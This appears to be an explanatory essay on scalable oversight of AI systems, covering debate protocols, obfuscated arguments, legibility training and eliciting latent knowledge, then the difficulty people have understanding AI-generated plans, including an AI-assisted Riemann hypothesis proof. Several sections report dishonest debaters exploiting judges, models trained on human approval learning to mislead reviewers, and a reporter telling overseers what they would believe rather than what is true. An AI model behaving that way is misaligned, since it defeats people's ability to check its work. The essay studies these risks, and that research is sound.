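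The two systems also have to be about equally strong, or the stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. In an interview with Reed (2026), Irving drew a comparison with Lyndon Johnson's time as majority leader of the US Senate. Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he watched senators leave the chamber and called it when the numbers favoured him. He had no opponent of similar skill to tell everybody what he was doing. In an AI debate, developers can supply an equally strong opponent by having the same model play both sides.

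It is less clear that people are good enough judges. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One system says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other defends the lemma, and they argue until the dispute narrows to one small inference, which may still contain words the judge doesn't know. The critic can't keep switching to new objections, because it has committed to a location for the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this and leave open whether people can judge such debates reliably.

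Even if the judge rules correctly, she learns only whether one inference holds, and she couldn't explain the proof. Some debate researchers want more than that. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debates moderated by people, hopes that whenever people rely on an answer, someone will have fully understood why it is correct. A debate that narrows quickly to one step saves human checking time partly by giving up that full understanding.

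### A fixed number of human judgements

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest system has unlimited computing power. The honest system can win without doing much more work than solving the problem requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge does far less work than either system.

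In a simple version, the proposer writes out its argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic, which has learned to predict human judgements, checks every step and points to one that a person would reject. The person looks only at that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. They apply this to legal contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. If a method needs three judgements of twenty minutes each, a person spends an hour on a contract whether it has a hundred clauses or a hundred thousand.

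The competition between the two systems is essential because earlier methods, which let a weak checker verify the work of a single powerful system, require a mathematically exact task. The main theorems behind those methods fail when some steps depend on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula.

The fixed number applies during training. Once the systems are in use, nobody judges at all, and people trust the proposer's output unless the critic points out a flaw. If the physicists used the method this way, they would be relying on the critic's silence, which is good evidence only if the critic would have noticed a flaw.

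The proposer must also be able to write out its full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version a person could judge may have far too many steps for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. A system trained on millions of simulated plasmas might recognise a dangerous field immediately, but to justify that judgement in steps a physicist could check, it might have to go through all the simulations.

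### A flaw that neither system can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on a long series of practice debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges. The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. For debates between AI systems, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can question this copy, which can't adjust its answers to fit the later debate because it hasn't seen it.

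Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there must be a mistake but neither can find it. They illustrate the problem with a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one can say the same about the proof that the quick test works.

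A judge might not be fooled by this example, because the two arguments look so different. The physics debates were more worrying. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they couldn't find a general way to tell them from honest ones.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and nobody knows which. To have a 95% chance of finding it, people must check 950 steps. At twenty minutes each, that takes about 317 hours, or eight working weeks for one person, so the AI systems have saved them almost no time. If the argument could fail only when 100 of its steps were wrong, 29 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one bad step, in less than ten hours.

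A model that accurately imitated the physicists' judgement could check all 1,000 steps for them. Barnes and Christiano mention this possibility, but it doesn't help if the argument is too long even for a model to go through. They conclude that debate may let people check arguments too large to understand unaided, but that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither small enough nor robust enough. They note that experts are often right to be 90% confident of something without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could verify, because their confidence comes from years of experience with similar cases.

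### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) made the critic's job easier in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The critic estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, instead of having to find the flaw.

The *prover* gives an answer and splits its argument into parts. The *estimator* assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and marks its probability as too high or too low. It splits that part again, and the process repeats until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points if the estimator's later probabilities or the person's final verdict confirm the direction of the error, and it earns more for larger errors.

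Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither system can tell which. In an ordinary debate, the critic has to pick one and is wrong nine times in ten. The estimator can instead assign each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains very little. If the prover hides the flaw among ten smaller parts in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

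An honest prover must be able to answer every part of its own argument correctly. The argument must also be *stable*, which means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part of a *ρ-stable* argument is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. For the majority to disappear, 100 of the 400 would have to be mistaken, which is one in four, so ρ is 4. In a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand can make the conclusion wrong every time, so ρ is 1,000.

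Stability also determines how many debates training needs. With *d* rounds in each debate, developers need roughly ρ*ᵈ* debates to get a useful signal. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is about a thousand debates. If the critic picked at random among ten parts in each round, developers would need about a hundred thousand.

If a correct argument is unstable, the prover loses. This errs on the side of safety, but the physicists might have to reject a good reactor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The physicists could use debate to check the claim that the wall material survives, if dozens of separate experiments support it, and ask for a formal proof of the long magnetic field calculation.

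The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of parts in a split. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The paper proves that a good enough estimator exists, but its method of constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Researchers will have to test whether ordinary training finds such an estimator. In an earlier version, the main theorem also had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the authors found and fixed.

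### Training a system to be easy to check

A system may produce unreadable work just because nobody rewarded it for readable work. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train for *legibility*, meaning how easily a person can follow an output and find its errors.

Researchers used school mathematics problems with known answers to train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained a larger model in two roles, one writing correct solutions that the verifier would accept and the other writing incorrect solutions that it would accept. They then retrained the verifier on the larger model's solutions and repeated the process. Over several rounds, people working under a time limit got better at judging the solutions meant to be correct, although no person had taken part in the training.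 When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

The model that wrote readable solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct. The physicists might accept a somewhat worse reactor design if they could check it in a year instead of ten. But the verifier learned from an answer key, and there isn't one for new reactors. Developers would have to train for legibility on solved problems and hope that the model's work stayed legible on unsolved ones. The people in the experiment also became less accurate at judging the deliberately wrong solutions, so training for legibility can make dishonest work more convincing.

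### How well people judge

The first debate experiment, run by Irving and colleagues, involved no people. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, three chosen by each side. The programs couldn't lie about the pixels, but the dishonest one could choose misleading ones. The honest side did much better when its opponent had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it.

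Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters had read a story and argued over the answer to a question about it. The judges, some people and some weaker models, saw only the debate and the passages the debaters quoted from the story.

Both experiments imitate a gap in intelligence by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. This makes the experiments easier to run, but it also means that a true quotation from the story can settle a question at once. The physicists already have all four thousand pages, so a quotation from the magnetic field chapter wouldn't help them much.

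A more recent experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), comes closer to their situation by using ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expert knowledge to assess. The researchers recorded what the judges believed beforehand, to avoid crediting debate with answers the judges already knew.

| What the debate was about | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
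|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten digit, four pixels shown | Image classifier | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| A handwritten digit, six pixels shown | Image classifier | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| A story the judge hadn't read | Language model | 48% | 76% |
| A story the judge hadn't read | People | 60% | 88% |
| Scientific and technological discoveries | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The improvement on scientific questions would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.028), but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a *p*-value of 1.0, this is no evidence for the paper's claim that the benefit carried over.

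The failure of the weaker AI judges could mean that people have to spend more time checking. Irving and colleagues expected that judging every debate would take too much human time, so they proposed training models to predict people's verdicts. Those predictions have to change for the same reasons that people's verdicts do, or developers will need more human judges than they hoped.

In *consultancy*, a single consultant, human or AI, argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments by three research groups, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. The physicists would therefore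 do better to have two systems debate the design than to question only the system that made it.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows by having weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. The researchers measured ability on a scale like chess ratings, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. They estimated that a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model, could bridge a 400-point gap 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in spotting a backdoor in computer code and 9.4% in a war game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that success in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

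Accuracy only slightly better than chance isn't good enough for checking a reactor. However, the original debate proposal calls for long training to debate honestly, which these systems didn't have. The games also tested models as overseers, and the 2026 experiment suggests that people may learn more from a debate than weaker models do.

According to *READY or Not* (2026), a meta-analysis of 106 studies found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. That comparison is most useful when somebody knows which of the two is better. The physicists don't know whether the AI critic is right about the magnetic field, so they can't leave the decision to it.

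It isn't clear how much AI companies use these methods. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading company using such protocols in production. Irving told Reed that the main companies' plans for superintelligence all include some version of scalable oversight, along with training the models' character and monitoring them closely. He thinks this combination could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that aren't superintelligent, and he expects a marked change once they are.

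### Judges who approve the wrong answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training models on human approval affects the people who give it. They trained language models to answer questions about a long text and to write short programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer.

People approved the models' work more often after the training, but the models weren't any better at the tasks. Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

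The people in this experiment judged alone and in a hurry, so it doesn't show that they would do as badly with a good AI critic and a week to think. But real checking often has time limits too, and somebody has to decide how to treat checks that are unfinished when time runs out. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people had ten minutes to review each court case, and the software marked a requirement as satisfied if they hadn't finished checking it. A laboratory reviewing a reactor would be wiser to treat unfinished checks as failures.

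Persuasion raises a similar worry. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Such systems may also be able to talk a tired physicist out of an objection. Debate looks especially risky because developers reward the debating systems for being convincing.

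Irving and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They considered rewarding both systems for honesty, but nobody can define honesty well enough to measure it, and two systems with a shared reward could agree on the same lie. They preferred to keep the systems opposed, so that each gains by exposing the other's manipulation, and to keep statements short, so that manipulating a judge would take several of them. The best evidence on their side comes from Khan and colleagues, who found that judges got *more* answers right as the debaters became more persuasive. Persuasiveness seems to help a system more when it is defending the truth than when it is defending a falsehood, at least when a quotation can settle the matter.

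When the truth is hard to explain, the debater arguing for it may lose to an equally skilled opponent. Irving and colleagues worry about a judge who already believes something false. Even if both systems can identify the error, the one that benefits can leave it uncorrected, and the other has only a few sentences to change a belief the judge has held for years. They suggest using several judges, training them, or at least finding out which questions people judge badly. A majority vote won't help if the judges share the same false belief.

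*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes another kind of help, for people talking to a single AI system. A separate model, the warden, reads the conversation and can privately warn the person after each turn. It might warn a physicist, for example, that the system changed the subject when she asked about cracks in the coils. The warden doesn't have to be able to predict whether the coils will crack, but it has to be trustworthy, and she has to believe it over a system that may be more persuasive.

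### What the system knows and what people would believe

Barnes and Christiano ultimately want debate to ensure that if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it tells people what those consequences are. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, explains why this may be difficult even when people can question the model freely.

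The report describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system might predict this accurately, but the people would see what looks like the diamond and be satisfied.

Something similar could happen in the reactor. Suppose the design system can predict that a magnet will crack and that, before that, the heat will disable the nearest sensor, so the control room will show normal readings. The physicists want to ask the system whether the magnet is intact, so developers train an extra part of it, the *reporter*, on thousands of past cases in which people know what happened.

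One reporter that would do well in training looks up what the system has worked out about the magnet and translates it into English. Another reports what it predicts a person looking at the instruments would believe. In every training case, people know the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only when people would be wrong, which is when the physicists most need to know. Giving the physicists better instruments or an AI assistant doesn't remove the difficulty, because the second reporter could learn to predict what people with those aids would believe.

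The Alignment Research Center wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, and it discarded proposals as soon as somebody thought of a way they could fail. Its failure to find one therefore doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the second reporter. The first might be easier to learn for a system trained only on plasma physics, because the system has already worked out that the magnet will crack and would need to model what people believe to learn the second. A language model can probably do that already, because it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

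There is also some experimental evidence that people can find out what a model knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever a question contained the name "Bob". They then trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity, using questions without Bob. The detectors could often recover the right answer when the model gave the wrong one, including on questions harder than any used to train them. But the researchers had trained in the mistakes themselves and knew all the right answers. The physicists could train a detector on magnets that people already understand, but they would not know the right answers for the new one until they had built it.

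## Whether people can come to understand the plan, and how long it takes

Suppose no person or AI system can find anything wrong with the magnetic field chapter, and a prototype runs well. The physicists would still like to know why the field works before they spend billions on it. Finding out might take a year or the rest of their careers, and some philosophers would say it might be impossible.

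### Could a plan be too hard for any human?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. He builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough memory and time. Deutsch takes the human brain to be such a machine, and a superhuman AI system would be another. The AI system may think much faster and keep more in mind at once, but people can take longer, write things down and use computers. He concludes that only speed and memory limit what people can understand, and that technology can extend both.

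Carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it, though. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. A physicist who worked through the AI system's calculation by hand, one multiplication at a time, would be in the same position. Deutsch thinks people come to understand things in a different way, by guessing explanations and criticising them, and that this process can reach any explanation. The history of science gives that idea some support, but it is a conjecture, unlike Turing's theorem.

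Colin McGinn, another philosopher, thinks some truths may be closed to human minds. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of that theory. A monkey can't grasp what an electron is, however long it tries, and McGinn sees no reason why humans should be free of such limits. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know their own consciousness by introspection and the brain through their senses, and he argues that neither can give them the concept that would connect the two. He thinks the connection has a natural explanation, which a different kind of mind might be able to understand.

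Deutsch's side can reply that monkeys don't make explanations, while people have explained many things their ancestors never needed to know about, including electrons. But nobody can list the explanations that people have missed for lack of a concept, so past successes can't settle whether some explanations are beyond us. The physicists couldn't settle it by studying the magnetic field either, because after ten years of failure they still wouldn't know whether they were unable to understand the explanation or just needed more time.

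There may also be no short explanation of why a plan works. Suppose you colour every whole number red or blue, and you want to avoid giving one colour to all three numbers in any set like 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed by computer that you can do this for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their proof took up 200 terabytes. Each case is easy to follow, but nobody knows an explanation of why this becomes impossible at 7,825 that is much shorter than going through the cases. Similarly, one shape for a magnetic coil might perform better than millions of others because 400 small effects happen to add up.

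Logicians can prove that there is no general way to calculate how long the reasons for a statement might need to be. If a computer could calculate, from the length of any theorem, a maximum length for its shortest proof, it could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length. Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no computer can decide this for every statement.

Even if Deutsch is right, people have limited time. Suppose the explanation of the magnetic field is 100,000 pages long. At an hour a page, which is quick for unfamiliar physics, one person would need 100,000 hours to read it, more than the roughly 80,000 hours in a working life. A hundred physicists could read a thousand pages each in about six months, but each would then know only a hundredth of the explanation, and someone would have to fit the parts together. If people can't understand the explanation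 before they have to decide about the reactor, it helps them decide little more than one they could never understand.

### Making the plan shorter

Removing unneeded parts of a plan is one way to save reading time. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari had to do this in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). A gravitational wave slightly changes the distance between mirrors, and a detector measures the change with laser light. The researchers used a program to search for new arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts. In simulation, the best designs would let astronomers observe a volume of the universe up to 50 times as large as the best earlier designs would.

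Adhikari said in an interview that the first designs looked alien and were too complicated for people to understand. The physicists cleaned them up and spent months working out what one of them did. It sent the light around an extra ring, kilometres long, before measuring it, which reduced quantum noise. Unnecessary parts had made this idea look alien. Russian physicists had worked out the theory decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in an experiment. The team published 50 designs for other scientists to study, and nobody has yet explained all of them. Nobody has built one at full scale, so the evidence that they work comes from simulation.

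Cutting too much from a plan makes it harder to understand. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, in three papers totaling about 70 pages. He left out many steps, and other mathematicians took about three years to write complete accounts, which were several hundred pages long. The physicists should therefore remove spare magnets from the design but keep the explanation of why each remaining magnet is there.

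Shortening a proof by hand can take decades. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a basic kind of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians published the first volume of a shorter version in 1994 and the tenth in 2023.

### Finding the new idea and teaching it

Once the plan is short enough, the physicists have to find the part that is new to them. They already understand most of the reactor, so they would save time by studying only the unfamiliar magnetic method.

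Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess far better than people. AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*, before choosing a move. The researchers paired lines of play it chose with plausible ones it had rejected, then looked for a second list, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that *v*·*z* was higher for the chosen line in every pair. Such a *v* stands for something AlphaZero takes into account in those positions, and the researchers treated it as a concept.

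They then discarded most of these concepts. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't already have it could learn it from examples and choose better moves in new positions. The concept also had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

The researchers discarded every concept that a weaker program couldn't learn. Four grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, but the study had only four participants and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The result also doesn't show that people could learn the discarded concepts. The grandmasters learned from examples without any explanation in words, so although they could predict more of AlphaZero's moves, they might not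 have been able to say why the moves were good.

Go players have learned a lot from AI systems in the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move so unusual that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. During 40 days of training, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver says that top players now study and use AlphaGo Zero's openings. Unlike the physicists, who can't build hundreds of reactors, Go players can try an opening hundreds of times and see whether they win.

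A new idea is easier to teach if people already know the tools it uses. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. On a large square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs. If you shrink the spacing to 1/5, each has 12, because you can move 5 steps in one direction, or 3 in one and 4 in the other. That gives about 6*n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a well-chosen grid, meaning that the number of pairs never grows as fast as *n*¹⁺ᵟ for any fixed δ above zero.

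In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this, and the same month mathematicians published an account of the disproof for human readers. The model used algebraic number theory, which specialists already knew well, so the mathematicians mainly had to learn how to apply it to points on a surface. The number of hours they spent isn't public. The physicists may have more to learn, because no one has seen their magnetic method before.

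### Testing whether anyone understands

People tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out how these worked, people rated their understanding lower. A physicist who has just read a clear summary by an AI system could easily make the same mistake about the magnetic field.

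Asking the physicists for predictions is a better test. A colleague could weaken one magnet by 2% in a simulation, and the physicists would write down what they expect to happen to the plasma before seeing the result. They could compare their predictions with those of colleagues who had read only the summary. If both groups predicted equally well, the extra study would have added little.

A correct idea can fail the prediction test at first. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system, with its circular orbits, made worse predictions than Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred model. Similarly, the physicists might have the right explanation of the field and still predict less accurately than a colleague with a good table of past results. The test works best on changes that nobody has tried before, where such a table doesn't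 help.

A harder test of understanding is whether someone can rebuild the plan without looking at it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a result on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude had found after more than 600 failed approaches to the hypothesis itself. According to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Youness Lamzouri then confirmed the result by a different and more intuitive route, and went further than Claude had. He couldn't have done that if he had only memorised Claude's argument.

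Go experts learned many of the best moves of top programs without learning when those programs would fail. In 2022 researchers trained an AI system to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs, and it found a way to win by surrounding a group of KataGo's stones that itself encircled other stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play. Professionals had studied such programs for years without noticing this weakness.

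### What Alpöge says he does not understand

People are now trying to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which machines certified in a day. This is the largest attempt so far to understand something an AI system produced. Levent Alpöge, who announced the proof on 20 November, can explain the idea he started from but not everything that Claude built on it.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the mathematician began with the work of Sergei Stepanov, who proved something similar in an easier setting in 1969. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. It uses a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but has a zero, repeated *m* times, at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If there are *N* solutions, *Nm* can't exceed *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*.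 Stepanov used calculus to count the repeats, and that doesn't work for whole numbers.

Alpöge's substitute was a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be. Alpöge gives the length as √*X* for a sum that counts primes up to *X*, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Counting primes up to a million would therefore take a chain of a thousand lifts. Alpöge wrote that this detail would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

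After that, he was less sure of what was going on. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he acknowledged limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, the highly symmetrical functions that the proof relies on. His description of Claude's parts came from a machine-written summary, and he warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". He has promised to learn the argument and write it up properly.

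Some mathematicians thought he should have done that first. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, Hindustan Times reports. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge using Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. He said Alpöge had found the book with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense, and that the work on RH could now begin.

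### Ten days of translation

Nobody outside can count the pages of Claude's written version, because Alpöge hasn't released it. His statement said it had come to more than 250,000 pages, so he wouldn't post it, but on 23 November he said the number was a joke. A figure of 60,000 pages also circulated. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the joke concerned the written version and not the code, which exists and is valid.

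The code was also hard to study. Only one of its files contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. A volunteer project called rh-trim found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including established theories that Lean's library lacked. When the volunteers automatically removed everything the main theorems didn't use, the code shrank by about 8% at most, and the result didn't compile.

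On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions of the proof, both written by Claude. ITHome quotes Sernau as saying that he had expanded the definitions until the whole proof was one long, flat argument, simplified that, and then packed it up again. This exposed repetition across separate files. Some parts needed completely new arguments. The compact version has about 76,000 lines, down from more than 17 million, and passed independent checks. The other version is meant for readers, includes explanations and a guide, and is about four times as long. At release, no mathematician had read either version in full.

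ITHome estimated from these figures that a written proof might take fewer than 1,300 pages, but its calculation relied on Alpöge's made-up figure of 250,000 pages. Attempts to write the proof out are better evidence of its length. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo used three AI tools, Claude, Codex and Gemini, to turn the code into ordinary mathematics. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and left several intermediate results without readable proofs. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that by the end of the month Rubinstein had set out the main argument in 15 steps, and that two other AI-assisted accounts had appeared, a 1,155-page one by Bartosz Naskręcki and a 1,687-page one from a project called rh-lean-roadmap. At an hour a page, one person working full-time would need about 29 weeks to read Naskręcki's account and 42 to read the other.

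Rubinstein's analysis explains part of the idea. According to Root.cz, the proof constructs objects that have to be highly divisible but can't be very large. These requirements conflict. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so if it is also smaller than 1,000, it must be zero. Divisibility seems to serve the same purpose here as repeated zeros did for Stepanov.

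Readers of the AI-assisted accounts also have to check the English explanations, because Lean certified only the code. A fluent account could give a wrong reason for a correct step. Readers can compare each stated result with the corresponding one in the code, but no program can confirm an explanation of why a step matters. Nobody had independently reviewed any of these accounts in full by the end of November.

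Estimates of how long mathematicians will take to understand the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis are still rough. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, which summarises a WIRED article, says they will probably need months. Hindustan Times says "months, or even years". The mathematician Abhishek Saha told WIRED that mathematicians working together could reduce the proof to a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000.

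Earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which confines the zeros to a strip instead of a line, along with a 199-page paper. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that on 22 October Alexander Dunn, a mathematician whose techniques had contributed to the work, said he believed one version of the proof was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it. People had already edited that version to make it more readable. If specialists needed more than two weeks to review a paper in ordinary mathematical language, a few months seems optimistic for fully understanding Alpöge's proof.

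### A proof written by a person

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo appeared online. Masullo had worked without AI for nearly 12 years on a more general form of the hypothesis. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Conrad, his former supervisor, had been reading drafts for months and that the two had expected to spend another year on the text. They released it early because they didn't want people to conclude that creative mathematics now required AI.

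Masullo's paper isn't yet a proof. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it, and those problems still need to be resolved. Masullo had left himself a note on page 522 to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. He calls the paper incomplete (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), an earlier attempt of his had failed, and many number theorists are withholding judgement.

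Claude's code therefore gives mathematicians a correct proof that nobody can explain. Masullo can explain his own argument, but it may not be correct. If his strategy works, it might give mathematicians an explanation sooner than Claude's code will. Machine checking could also help him if other people formalise his manuscript.

### What mathematicians have learned so far

According to a column in The New Indian Express, the mathematician Terence Tao said of the AI proof, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," and compared the work to strip-mining. The column doesn't say where he made the remark, and he sounds milder in other reports. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, he says that the proof will take time to digest, but that there is at least a human author to consult. Maksym Radziwill of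 New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the AI's "proof" shouldn't count as a proof in the full sense. They say a proof has a special value because it gives you a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anybody's word, since in principle you can check it yourself. To do that, you need to be able to understand it, and other people need to be able to share its ideas with you. Code that nobody can follow meets neither condition.

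That argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on the words "in principle". Hardly anyone has checked the whole proof about finite simple groups, and mathematicians who use it rely on their colleagues. In principle, someone with enough patience could also read the 76,000 lines of the compact Riemann proof. The two proofs differ in how long they would take to read and how much the reader would learn. De Toffoli and Duede's stronger argument is that mathematicians want ideas from a proof as well as certainty, and a certificate supplies only certainty.

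Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is still very useful, even without knowing why. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that hundreds of existing theorems assume the hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption.

Shing-Tung Yau is also confident that mathematicians will get an explanation they can follow, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof had used many things that people had "toyed with", but that at first glance the new proof used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the new proof was new theory rather than existing technique.

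Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls that Tao said in March that people valued the problem because solving it would probably require new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein's analysis already describes a surprising connection between the distribution of primes and elliptic curves, a different area of number theory. If that account holds up, "almost nothing" was a fair description of the first few days but will soon be out of date.

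It will take more to show that people understand the proof. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to further functions. The extension relies on three assumptions that people still have to compare with the published theorems they come from. Extending a method used to be good evidence that somebody understood it, but now an AI system may be able to do it too. A mathematician who wants to show understanding would therefore have to predict which functions the method fails for, or rebuild the main argument without help, as Lamzouri did with Claude's earlier result.

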